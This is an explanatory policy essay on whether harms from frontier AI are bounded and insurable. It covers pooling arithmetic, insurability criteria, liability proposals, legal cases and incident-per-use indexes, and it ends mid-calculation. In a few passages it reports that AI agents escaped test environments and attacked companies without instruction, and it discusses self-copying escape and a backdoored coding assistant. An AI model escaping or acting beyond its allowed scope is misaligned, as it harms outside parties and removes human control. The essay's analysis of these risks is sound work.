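# Are Most Harms from Frontier AI Locally Bounded and Insurable?

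## What it means for a harm to be bounded and insurable

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them, such as chatbots, coding assistants and agents that carry out tasks on a user's computer. Governments must decide which laws and institutions should deal with the losses these systems cause, and that decision depends partly on what the harms are like. Some people claim that most of the harms resemble a factory accident, which has a known site, known victims and a measurable cost. On this view, the harms are locally bounded, meaning that they stay within an identifiable place or set of victims, and insurable, meaning that insurers can price and cover them at a premium buyers will pay without endangering their own solvency.

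Defenders of the claim point to everyday cases, such as an airline's chatbot inventing a refund rule, a fraudster cloning a voice, or a coding tool leaving a security hole in a customer's website. Each is a separate event, with a victim who can sue and usually a company that can pay. After enough of these events, an insurer can estimate how often they occur and what they cost. The defenders conclude that the tools used in other industries are enough: product liability (the law that makes producers pay for damage caused by their defective products), contracts, insurance, inspection and a firm's own written safety plan. They think a special regime for AI, designed around a catastrophe that has not happened, would burden useful products for little gain.

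Opponents accept that everyday harms are bounded and insurable but deny that this settles the question. They worry about a flaw in one model that thousands of firms use, large-scale attacks by criminals or states using a model, and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Such damage could exceed everything the developer and its insurers own. Liability and insurance compensate for losses and encourage care beforehand through the prospect of having to pay, but both functions require someone who is still able to pay. Opponents therefore argue that policy should be designed mainly around global catastrophe, with everyday harms such as those from faulty chatbots as a minor concern.

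### Why pooling works

An insurer promises to pay for a certain kind of loss in return for a premium. Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015), in *Insurability of Cyber Risk*, divide a suitable premium into the expected loss, a charge for expenses, and a safety loading, an extra charge made because losses fluctuate and the insurer may have estimated them wrongly. A limit is the most the insurer will pay under a policy, and an exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from cover. Insurers also buy insurance themselves, called reinsurance, to pass on risks that have become too concentrated, as Cutler and Zeckhauser explain in *Reinsurance for Catastrophes and Cataclysms*. All of this cover depends on capacity, the capital that insurers and reinsurers are willing to commit to a kind of risk.

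The reason an insurer can bear a risk that would ruin its customer is mostly arithmetic. Take 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance in any year of a $1 million loss, and suppose that no loss makes any other more likely. The expected loss per policy is 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000. For one policy alone that average is a poor guide, since the customer loses either nothing or a million. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far outcomes stray from their average, is

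$1,000,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $99,500,

nearly ten times the expected loss. But when losses are independent, the standard deviation of the average over n policies is the single-policy figure divided by √n. With 10,000 policies that means dividing by 100, which leaves about $1,000.

Suppose the insurer charges $13,000, which includes a loading of $3,000 before running costs. It collects $130 million, expects 100 claims, and loses money only if more than 130 arrive, which happens in fewer than two years in a thousand. An insurer with only 100 such policies at the same price collects $1.3 million and loses money if it receives more than one claim, which happens about one year in four. Each customer's risk is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the size of the pool.

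This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that losses are independent. If many policyholders suffer losses together because of a shared cause, adding policies helps much less. The second is that the insurer's 1% estimate is correct. If the true chance is 1.5%, the expected loss is $15,000 a policy and the insurer loses money in about nineteen years out of twenty. A bigger pool makes this worse, because a large insurer is less likely than a small one to be saved by a year with unusually few claims.

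The reinsurer Gen Re thinks the difficulty with AI lies in the second assumption. Its *Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot* uses the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where one can estimate the odds, and uncertainty, where one cannot. Its worked example also has 10,000 policies, here covering cyber losses at a premium of $15,000 each. About 2% of the customers suffer a contained incident every year at an average cost of $250,000, so the insurer expects to pay out $50 million of its $150 million in premiums. It can check the incident rate and the average cost against its own past claims. It has no such claims for a hidden backdoor in an AI coding assistant that 4,000 of the customers use.

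### Berliner's criteria, and two ways of knowing too little

In 1982 the insurance scholar Baruch Berliner listed nine conditions for a risk to be insurable. As Biener and colleagues set them out, five are actuarial, two concern the market and two concern society:

1. Randomness of loss occurrence: losses happen by chance, independently of one another, and at a rate the insurer can predict.
2. Maximum possible loss: no single event costs so much that it threatens the insurer's solvency.
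3. Average loss per event: the typical claim is moderate.
4. Loss exposure: enough losses occur each year for averages to mean something.
5. Information asymmetry: the customer's private knowledge, and the customer's freedom to grow careless, stay within tolerable bounds.
6. Insurance premium: the price covers the insurer's costs and a return on its capital, and customers can still afford it.
7. Cover limits: the insurer will pay enough for customers to find the policy worth having.
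8. Public policy: the cover agrees with society's values and gives nobody a reason to commit a crime.
9. Legal restrictions: the law allows the cover, and is stable enough for both parties to know what they have agreed.

These conditions conflict with one another, and the conflict between maximum loss and cover limits matters most for AI. An insurer can make nearly any hazard manageable by agreeing to pay for very little of it. Biener and colleagues judged the largest cyber losses manageable partly because insurers limit what they pay. But they also describe insurers who, unsure what an average cyber incident costs, set such low limits and high deductibles (the part of each loss that the customer bears) that their policies are of little use to firms' risk managers.

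Writers disagree somewhat about how strictly to apply the nine criteria. *Un-Insurable Generative AI Harms* (Selby, 2024), a white paper for a privacy consultancy, treats all nine as necessary, so a risk that fails one is probably uninsurable. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) instead grades how serious the difficulty is on each criterion, and acknowledges that the grades are subjective. Generative AI does worst on maximum loss, average loss and information asymmetry. Grading seems closer to what insurers do. Hurricane losses plainly violate the independence criterion, yet insurers paid for part of the damage from Hurricane Katrina.

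Information asymmetry takes two forms. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once somebody else will pay. A company that spends $50,000 a year on staff who check its chatbot's answers has less reason to keep them when a policy covers wrong answers. Adverse selection causes problems earlier, when a policy is sold, because customers who know they are risky are the keenest to buy.

Adverse selection can make a pool that looks sound lose money. Suppose half of the 10,000 policyholders are firms with a 0.5% chance of the $1 million loss, half are firms with a 1.5% chance, and the insurer cannot tell which are which. The average is still 1%, and $13,000 still looks like a safe price. But the careful firms expect to lose only $5,000 a year, and many of them will decline to pay $13,000. If they all leave, the insurer has 5,000 customers with an expected loss of $15,000 each, and it loses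 money at the old price. If risk varies more gradually across firms, each price increase drives out the most careful firms that remain.

Jia and colleagues report a hint of adverse selection in a survey of 600 people who make or influence insurance decisions for companies in six countries. Firms that used generative AI heavily, or had already suffered severe failures with it, wanted cover more than other firms did. Adverse selection would produce this pattern, but so would firms learning from experience that they needed insurance. The usual remedies for adverse selection are deductibles, audits, certificates and duties to report incidents, and Jia and colleagues recommend several of these for AI. The remedies matter to the wider dispute because defenders of the ordinary tools want insurance to make firms safer as well as to compensate their victims, and insurance can make firms safer only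 if insurers can tell careful firms from careless ones.

### Place, money and insurance

The phrase "bounded and insurable" covers three properties. A harm may be confined to a place or a known group of victims, its total cost may be within what those responsible can pay, and it may be insurable. A small workshop fire has all three properties, which is perhaps why people easily confuse them.

The Deepwater Horizon disaster illustrates how a harm can be bounded without being fully insurable. On 20 April 2010, an explosion killed eleven people on a drilling rig working for the oil company BP in the Gulf of Mexico, and the well then poured oil into the sea for 86 days. The damage was large but confined to an area that could be mapped. Some of the loss was easy to settle. Claims Journal's *Transocean Says Insurance Covers $560 Million Oil Rig Loss* (2010) reported that the rig's owner, Transocean,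 had full cover for its sunken platform. The remaining losses far exceeded anyone's cover. Early estimates in the actuarial firm Milliman's *Deepwater Horizon* (2010) put the project participants' cover at $1.4 billion and suggested that insured losses for everybody affected might pass $3.5 billion. BP's main policy had a limit of $700 million and came from a captive, an insurer that BP itself owned, so even this payment only moved BP's own money. Artemis' *Insured losses from Deepwater Horizon may hit $6 billion* reports that the rating agency Fitch put the insured losses higher, at $4 billion to $6 billion.

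BP's costs were far higher. The company recognised charges of $40.9 billion in 2010 alone, according to its *Annual Financial Report*, and by January 2018 the total had reached around $65 billion, as Bousso reported for Reuters in *BP Deepwater Horizon costs balloon to $65 billion*. Fitch's upper figure is less than a tenth of that total. The insurance estimates date from the first months, so the ratio is not exact, but even if they were off by several billion dollars, they would still be far below BP's costs.

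BP could pay because it was so large. A small operator with the same well would probably have gone bankrupt and left most of the claims unpaid. American law at the time made the responsible parties pay for the whole clean-up but capped their other damages at $75 million unless they had been grossly negligent or had broken certain rules. Some members of Congress wanted to raise the cap to $10 billion. Milliman wrote that one of the chief objections was that most energy insurers lacked the capacity to meet the resulting demand for cover. Firms too small to insure themselves might have had to leave the business. So a harm can be regional, with known victims and a known culprit, and still be too large for the insurance market to cover.

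A harm can also be geographically dispersed but financially bounded. The claimants in the copyright settlement between the AI developer Anthropic and book authors are not concentrated in any one place, but the settlement is a fixed sum that one company can pay. Even a small loss may be uninsurable. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) discusses "AI-washing", in which a firm misrepresents its use of AI to investors or customers. The resulting loss might be modest and confined to a few people, but insurers have long refused to cover deliberate wrongs and have no reason to make an exception when AI is involved.

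An insurer that calls an AI risk bounded may mean only that its own share of the loss is limited. In Gen Re's example, each of the 4,000 firms that share the coding assistant has a policy with a $2 million limit, so the insurer could owe at most $8 billion if the backdoor struck them all. If the insurer sets a lower limit of $100,000 for losses from a shared software supplier, its worst case falls to $400 million, a figure it can calculate without knowing how likely the event is. The lower limit helps keep the insurer solvent but does not reduce the damage. Any loss above $100,000 at each firm falls on the firm, its customers, or whoever it manages to sue.

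### Two meanings of "most"

The word "most" is even more ambiguous. People who say that most AI harms are small and separate are usually counting events, while those who disagree are usually thinking of expected loss, which is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. The two measures can support opposite conclusions even for quite ordinary risks.

Biener and colleagues studied 994 cyber losses from a database of publicly reported losses between 1971 and 2009. The median loss was $1.87 million, and a policy with a limit of $50 million would have covered 92% of the cases in full. By count, then, the vast majority of cyber losses in those years were insurable. But the mean loss was $40.5 million, more than twenty times the median. The published averages imply that the smaller half of the cases made up at most about 2% of the money lost, while the worst 5%, about fifty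 cases, made up more than four-fifths.

The largest case, at $13.3 billion, was money that passed through a single Bank of China branch after employees tampered with its anti-laundering controls. It is doubtful whether laundered money is a loss in the same sense as a ransom or a repair bill. Without that case, the rest of the worst 5% still account for roughly three-quarters of the remaining losses. The database leaves out anything below $100,000, so a full count would include an even larger share of small events. Losses like these, where a few very large events dominate the total, are called heavy-tailed.

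Whether most harms are bounded can depend on whether one counts incidents or claims. Selby's worst class of AI harm is an attack on a developer that alters its model for every company using it. He supposes that one such incident could bring millions of claims, perhaps hundreds of millions. His figures are guesses, but if they are anywhere near right, a single attack could produce more claims than years of separate chatbot errors.

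Even heavy-tailed loss data leave out events that have never happened, and including such events creates the widest gap between measuring "most" by number of incidents and measuring it by expected cost. Suppose AI products cause 10,000 incidents a year at an average of $100,000, for a total of $1 billion, and that each year there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 billion a year. In nearly every year, all the AI harms that occur would be small, local and insurable, but ten-elevenths of the expected harm would come from the catastrophe. If its chance is instead one in a million, its expected cost falls to $10 million a year, or 1% of the ordinary losses, and most harm is bounded and insurable by either measure. The yearly incident reports would look the same in both cases, so they can't show which probability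 is right.

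## The case that AI harms are ordinary, and the loss record behind it

People who oppose a special regime for AI rarely set out their whole argument in one place. Put together from several authors, and as strongly as possible, it goes like this:

1. The harms AI has caused so far are separate events, each with its own time, cause and consequences.
2. Each harm has an identifiable victim and somebody who can pay, such as the company that used the system, its supplier or an insurer.
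3. The sums fall in a range that firms and insurers already handle.
4. Claims make products safer, because companies fix the faults they have to pay for and insurers learn which precautions work.
5. The tools used in other industries are therefore enough, and governments need no special regime.

The conclusion follows from the loss record only if future harms resemble past ones in size and kind, and most of the disagreement is about whether they will. None of the writers who contribute parts of this argument defends all of it, and each makes an exception for catastrophes or something close to them.

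### Normal technology

Most of the theory comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They expect AI to spread slowly, because companies have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators before a new capability changes much. That leaves time to notice and correct accidents. They give developers and deployers (the companies that put an AI system to use) the main responsibility for preventing accidents, with safety regulation filling the gaps that market incentives leave.

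Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that this works comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the industry in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse safety outcomes and lost its licence. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety caused the commercial success, although a handful of companies is a small sample. As a counterexample, they cite social media companies, which have felt little pressure to make their recommendation algorithms safer because it is extremely hard to trace a particular harm to a particular algorithm. After a car crash, people usually know whose car it was. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media, so by their own account claims will improve safety only where somebody can trace the harm.

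They also argue that accidents from careless adoption do their damage "primarily locally", meaning that a country that regulates badly mostly hurts itself. They were asking whether countries would compete by neglecting safety, and they compare AI with nuclear power, where people near the plants felt the effects of poor safety and many countries turned against the technology. This is a looser claim than saying that the harm is locally bounded. Deepwater Horizon was local in their sense too, and its costs still far exceeded the available insurance.

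Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can do little to prevent misuse by training models to refuse. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, because the malicious part of the plan is in the attacker's other software. They would therefore put the main defences where attacks arrive: email filters, browser protections and staff training against phishing, and checks on purchases of materials against biological weapons. Liability and insurance play little part in this, because a court cannot make an anonymous attacker pay and the defences have to be in place before an attack.

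Their most disputed claim concerns misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero and that further research could settle this. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always either going to hit or miss, and more measurements resolved the question. They expect organisations to try AI systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. For example, if a robot broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it any power.

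That expectation looks less safe after the incidents of 2026. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and attacked companies without instruction. Outsiders were therefore harmed during the testing that was supposed to come before any such harm. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, rejects the category of speculative risk altogether and the idea that people can control advanced systems without aligning them first.

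Narayanan and Kapoor make two exceptions even for accidents. The first is a company so large that its failure could do enormous damage before the market can punish it. Their example is an agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on all of them. The second is an agent that might escape from an inconspicuous company and copy itself, which they treat as a case of misalignment. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

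Kapoor and Narayanan returned to misuse in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute as a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agrees with them that AI will affect jobs slowly but thinks its dangers justify extraordinary measures, including bans on releasing some products. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that adversaries can match the best models within months, so a ban would delay them only briefly. They would rather spend on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. Programmers have had free tools for years that find software flaws on a scale no human can match, and these ended up mainly helping defenders.

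Kapoor and Narayanan concede more in the same essay than they did in the original. Attackers do not have to wait for companies to adopt technology, so slow adoption gives no protection against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI might again upset the balance between attack and defence, as the early internet did when teenagers could bring down leading websites. They say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk, and admit that the United States government has done little of the work that resilience requires. Their position gives little support to leaving matters to insurers, since the measures they want include public funding, legislation and coordination between agencies.

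Narayanan and Kapoor's work is also difficult to use as support for the claim that AI harms are bounded. They write that if AI is a normal technology, entrenched discrimination, mass job losses in particular occupations, concentration of power and mass surveillance become far more important than catastrophes. These harms have no date and often no single culprit, so an insurer would have trouble saying when a loss occurred or whose policy should pay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that resilience is important against such diffuse harms too. Their theory therefore gives good support to the view that many accidents are separate and correctable, but very little to the view that most AI harm is insurable.

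### Contracts and familiar claims

In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an early 2025 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy analyst Dean Ball proposes that the parties to a transaction divide responsibility for foreseeable harms by contract. AI systems acting for each side would negotiate the terms based on the risk of the particular use. An AI company might offer a florist generous coverage for its losses and offer a hospital much less. Legislators could set minimum terms and require developers to publish basic information about their models. AI companies that took part would be shielded from tort claims, which are lawsuits over wrongs other than breach of contract.

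Ball prefers this to ordinary litigation because he thinks courts produce a few enormous awards and nothing for most victims. He also considers more conventional compromises, including one in which developers that followed industry best practice would be safe from negligence claims, and those that departed from it could rely on their liability insurance.

A reader objected in a comment on the essay that the main dispute about AI liability concerns people who have no contract with the developer. Ball says the contracts could provide compensation for bystanders, but bystanders would not take part in negotiating them, and the shield would take away their usual remedy. His proposal suits a software customer whose invoices go wrong much better than it suits someone an AI system defames.

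Ball makes an exception for catastrophic risks, which he says the contract system probably does not cover on its own. His example is an accidental pandemic that starts in a pharmaceutical company's research with an AI scientist. He also thinks liability gives companies only a weak incentive to guard against such events, because the costs are so extreme that managers tend to avoid thinking about them. For these risks, he suggests collective insurance with federal support, as in the nuclear industry, or technical standards aimed narrowly at catastrophe.

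Marsh, the largest of the insurance brokers that arrange cover for companies, argues in *Debunking Generative AI myth #3* that generative AI has so far extended and amplified familiar risks without creating a new class of risk. Companies leaked personal data, infringed copyright and sold faulty technology before they used generative AI. Marsh argues that a bodily injury is still a bodily injury when generative AI contributes to it, so the policy that covers bodily injuries should pay.

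Chubb, an insurer, takes the same view in *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* (2026) and applies it to specific losses. If an attacker tricks a chatbot into revealing customer records, the company would normally claim on its cyber policy. Professional liability insurance would cover a customer's loss from instructions the chatbot invented, and crime insurance would cover a transfer to a fraudster who used a cloned voice. Chubb also describes likely disputes, such as whether an "instruction" under a crime policy includes a video call, and notes that many crime policies do not cover payments that an AI tool sends to the wrong account by mistake.

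Marsh began pressing its view on insurers in October 2026, as more of them were adopting exclusions for AI. Nick Studer, the head of its brokerage business, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI risks would be a "backward step" that increased uncertainty and disputes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. He warned that Marsh would recommend other insurers to clients whose insurers imposed such exclusions. Studer also made a strong practical argument to investors, as Saini reports, that in many losses it will be impossible to separate AI from the other causes. A broad exclusion could therefore remove cover for an ordinary accident because somebody used an AI tool along the way.

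Marsh acts for insurance buyers and naturally wants broad policies for them. Companies with the opposite interest disagree with it. *Gallagher Re report warns traditional insurance is failing to cover AI-related liabilities* (Mixides, 2026) describes a white paper in which the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo, a British insurer of AI liabilities, conclude that existing insurance is not equipped for AI. In *Ready or Not*, Lockton Re (2026), another reinsurance broker, and Armilla, which sells AI insurance, argued that AI challenges traditional insurance. These interests don't make either side wrong, but they are a reason to weigh the arguments and not just count the firms on each side.

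Marsh's argument is weakest where it infers the size of a loss from its kind. Insurers have covered fire for centuries, but the same peril can burn one warehouse or a whole city. An insurer that knows a loss counts as a privacy breach still doesn't know how many policyholders will suffer one on the same day. Chubb accepts this in the same guide that calls AI a "multiplier" of existing perils. Chubb warns that an AI system can repeat one error across thousands of transactions, that customers depend on the same suppliers, and that losses may become more correlated as a result.

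Marsh has also made concessions. In its earlier article, it said that generative AI risks might eventually need separate treatment and that new technologies, including agents, might bring new classes of risk. In his letter, Studer wrote of "genuinely novel exposures" from agentic AI and autonomous decisions. He told investors that some AI risks already expose gaps in existing policies, and that he was open to the possibility of others that insurers had never contemplated.

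Lawyers at Hunton, a firm that handles insurance disputes, come closest to a claim about the size of most harms. In Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* (2026), they write that most AI events "could be severe without being catastrophic". Their hypothetical examples are an agent that makes unauthorised transactions, a robot that injures workers, and an AI-enabled cyberattack that spreads through a shared supplier. They concede that insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI causes civilisation-scale harm.

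The statement is carefully worded, but it is too weak to support the sceptical argument. Almost any forecast is compatible with the claim that most AI events could stay below catastrophe, and the lawyers give no count or probability to narrow it. The attack through a shared supplier is also an odd example for their list, because such an attack hits many policyholders at once. The statement is reasonable for the lawyers' purpose, which was to advise companies on reading their policies.

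### The cases and the sums

The best-known small case concerns Air Canada. In November 2022 its website chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's rules did not allow this. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay C$812, including interest and fees. The case fits the sceptical argument closely because it involved one victim, one solvent company and a small sum. But it may have little to do with frontier AI, since the conversation took place before ChatGPT was released and the tribunal did not establish what technology the chatbot used.

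The engineering firm Arup lost far more in early 2024, when an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes of colleagues and sent about HK$200 million, or $25 million, to accounts that fraudsters controlled. The criminals used the AI, a human approved the payments, and Arup was the victim. AI Central's *The coverage gap* therefore errs in grouping Arup with Air Canada as a case in which an AI system created liability for the company using it, with no human decision involved. The victim and the amount are known, but the fraudsters owe the money and no court can make them pay, so unless the police recover it, the loss stays with Arup and whatever crime insurance it had.

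Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google because its AI-written search summaries falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. According to AI Central, Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts after reading this, costing it $25 million in sales during 2024, and seeks more than $110 million in damages. No court has awarded it anything. The sum claimed is more than four times the company's reported lost sales, so it is a poor estimate of what the error cost. Wolf River was harmed as a third party, not as a customer of Google's AI, so Ball's contracts would protect it only if other people had included a term for its benefit.

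The largest sum by far is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by book authors over its downloading of pirated books. A federal judge gave the settlement preliminary approval that September. It comes to roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million works, and is about eleven times the Arup loss and Wolf River's minimum claim combined. The payment was for how Anthropic acquired its training material, not for anything a model did for a user. Whether it counts as one harm or a very large number depends on whether one counts lawsuits or claimants.

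AI Central reports that Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company. The Anthropic settlement is three times the upper figure. Anthropic could pay it because the company had raised a great deal of money from investors, so the case is stronger evidence that someone can pay for such a loss than that insurers can.

The wrongful-death suits are more serious in human terms and harder to put a figure on. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and those of several other families on undisclosed terms. In August 2025 the parents of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, and OpenAI denies responsibility. More families have since brought similar suits. Trout, Koyejo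 and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, think such cases could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars, because the victims were young and the defendants are rich.

Confidential settlements make it harder for an industry to learn from claims how to be safer. The defendants learn what their mistake cost, but other developers and their insurers may not. Trout and colleagues describe how anaesthetists dealt with this problem. Their malpractice premiums were rising in the 1970s, so their professional society worked with insurers to collect confidential records of closed claims and find out which practices prevented injuries. Doctors who adopted those practices paid 15% to 25% less for their insurance. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 100,000, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage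 fell from 56% to 32%.

This is probably the best precedent for the hope that insurance claims will make AI safer, but the anaesthetists had advantages that AI insurers lack, including that the human body did not change while they studied it. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, or increases eightfold over a one-year policy. By the time insurers have collected enough claims to learn from, many of those claims will involve systems no longer in use.

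### Counting incidents and lawsuits

Individual cases get publicity because they are unusual, so people use counts to judge whether harm is growing. Stanford University's annual AI Index uses the AI Incident Database, to which people submit press reports of harm. The 2025 edition listed 233 incidents for 2024, 56.4% more than the year before. In 2026 the insurance economist Martin Eling, who also co-wrote the cyber-loss study by Biener and colleagues and the survey by Jia and colleagues, compared four databases and found growth of between 29.7% and 62.2% a year. At the lower rate the number of incidents doubles in about 32 months, and at the higher rate in about 17 months.

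Lawsuits are closer to what a liability insurer pays for, which is presumably why Testudo keeps its own series of them. But their number depends heavily on what one counts. Trout and colleagues report that American consumers filed some 800 AI-related suits in 2025, up 140% from 2024, which implies around 330 the year before. For their own analysis, they used a database at George Washington University, removed duplicates to leave 411 cases, and then kept only those that involved generative AI, chatbots or similar systems. This excluded suits over self-driving cars, facial recognition and most hiring and credit-scoring software. Only 173 of the remaining cases were filed from 2023 to 2025, less than a quarter of the broader count for 2025 alone. The yearly number of these cases roughly tripled over that period.

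None of these figures measures insured losses. A database entry may describe an embarrassment that caused no financial loss. A lawsuit may fail, or it may concern something the defendant's policy does not cover. If a valid claim is smaller than the deductible, the insurer pays nothing. The figures may also miss some losses, because a company that loses money when its own AI agent deletes a database has good reason to keep quiet about it.

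Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, described "very limited claim activity to date" on the October 2026 call that Saini covers. This seems to be more direct evidence that AI harms are manageable, but there are two reasons to be careful with it. Legal claims take time, and even the tiny Air Canada dispute lasted fifteen months from the conversation to the decision. Claims that involve AI may also be hard to recognise. If Marsh and Chubb are right that most AI losses look like ordinary fraud, privacy breaches or bad advice, many insurers will file them under those headings, and we could infer little from a small number of "AI claims" about how often AI contributed to a loss.

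### Incidents per use

People are using AI much more, so growing counts do not mean that it is becoming more dangerous. Cristian Trout and colleagues tried to correct for the growth in use. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents, built two indexes that cover 2023 to 2025.

The incident index combines four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's reports on harmful content and its removal, Anthropic's account bans and child-safety reports, and the lawsuits in the George Washington database. The usage index combines the numbers of Google Gemini and OpenAI ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages and tokens (the fragments of text that models process) with companies' spending on access to models, which gets double weight.

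Incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350%. Each year, then, incidents were multiplied by 2 and usage by 4.5, and over two years the number of incidents per unit of use changed by a factor of

(2 ÷ 4.5)² ≈ 0.198,

a fall of about four-fifths. The unrounded indexes give nearly the same answer. Incidents in 2025 stood at 3.77 times their 2023 level and usage at 19.26 times, for a ratio of 19.6%.

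Trout and colleagues tested whether one unusual series was responsible for the fall in the ratio by leaving out each series in turn. The ratio still fell every time, ending between 11.2% and 30.9% of its 2023 level. They then left out every pair of series, and the ratio fell in 35 of 36 cases. It did not fall when they removed both the incident database and the lawsuits, which left only the companies' own disclosures. They attribute that result mainly to missing data for 2023. The tests suggest that the fall does not depend on any single series, but they cannot reveal a bias that most of the series share.

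Trout and colleagues acknowledge such biases. They have only three yearly figures, and some 2023 figures are missing. The incident index mixes harms that happened, attempts a company stopped, and allegations no court has judged. Most of the usage series describe consumers, although their work is aimed at insuring businesses. They also suspect that the incident database misses a growing share of incidents, because journalists lose interest as failures become routine.

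Under-reporting could explain a good part of the decline in recorded incidents per use, but probably not all of it. If AI had become no safer per use since 2023, incidents would have grown 19-fold along with usage. For the index to have risen less than fourfold, the share of incidents it captures would have had to fall to about a fifth of its earlier level. That is a big drop in two years, and it would have to affect lawsuits and company reports as well as the press.

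The usage figures could also explain part of the drop. Newer models often produce long chains of intermediate reasoning, so the same question uses many more tokens. Google also runs AI on ordinary searches, which adds an enormous volume of low-risk use. Both changes lower the ratio without making any particular task safer. A business that used AI for the same work in 2023 and 2025 could have seen a much smaller improvement than the index implies.

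The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller decline than the combined indexes, which imply a fall of more than half in an average year. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's actions and reports on harmful content grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about an eighth. Trout and colleagues think that OpenAI became better at detecting violations, which would hide a real improvement. That may well be right, but the data would look much the same if users were misbehaving nearly as often as before. On balance, the evidence favours some decline in reported trouble per use, but its size is very uncertain.

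Even if incidents per use have fallen as much as the index suggests, the cost of AI harm per use may not have. Suppose that in 2023 a million uses led to 1,000 incidents at $10,000 each, or $10 per use. By 2025 there are 20 million uses and 4,000 incidents, so the incident rate has fallen to a fifth of what it was. If incidents still cost $10,000 each, the cost per use has fallen to $2. But if just one of the 4,000 costs $160 million, the cost per use is back at $10, and if that one costs as much as Anthropic's settlement, it is $77. An index that counts every incident equally would show the same decline in all three cases.

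Trout and colleagues believe that the worst cases are getting worse. They point to the progression from Air Canada's refund in 2022 to Wolf River's claim and the wrongful-death suits in 2025 and 2026. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since it compares a tribunal's order with sums that plaintiffs have only demanded or might obtain. The largest loss also tends to rise as the number of incidents grows, even if AI systems become no more dangerous. Suppose that the chance of an incident costing more than a given sum halves whenever the sum doubles, and that these odds stay the same over time. With nearly four times as many incidents, the loss expected to be exceeded about once a year would be nearly four times as large.

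The distinction matters less to an insurer than to an engineer. The insurer has to hold enough capital to pay the worst loss, whether that loss is growing because AI can now do more damage or because people use it more.

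## What insurers cover, limit and exclude

Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so their policies usually show what they believe better than their published opinions do. If most AI harms are insurable, insurers should be covering them at prices and limits that customers accept. In 2026, a few specialist insurers sold policies that explicitly covered AI losses, while many general insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from theirs.

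### Policies that name AI

Affirmative coverage is cover that names AI losses and charges a premium for them. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold one such product, aiSure, since 2018. Jia and colleagues, Leung and colleagues and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by a Washington think tank, each describe parts of how it works:

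1. Munich Re and the company that sells an AI system agree on a measure of performance, such as the share of wrong answers, and on a threshold.
2. Munich Re's experts examine the system, and its error rate goes into the price.
3. The company guarantees to its customers that the system will meet the threshold, and Munich Re stands behind the guarantee.
4. If measured performance falls short, Munich Re pays. Nobody has to sue or prove negligence.

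CSIS reports that Munich Re insures a mortgage-screening tool that the insurer evaluated itself. As an invented example of how such cover could work, suppose a company guarantees that its software will get no more than 2% of mortgage applications wrong. Munich Re tests the software and finds an error rate of 1.5%. Over the next year, a lender uses it on 100,000 applications and finds that it got 3% wrong, which is 1,000 more errors than the guarantee allows. If the guarantee pays $500 for each extra error, the lender receives $500,000, or less if the policy has a lower limit.

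Bad luck would almost never trigger this payment. If the true error rate stays at 1.5%, the standard deviation of the measured rate over 100,000 applications is

√(0.015 × 0.985 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 0.0004,

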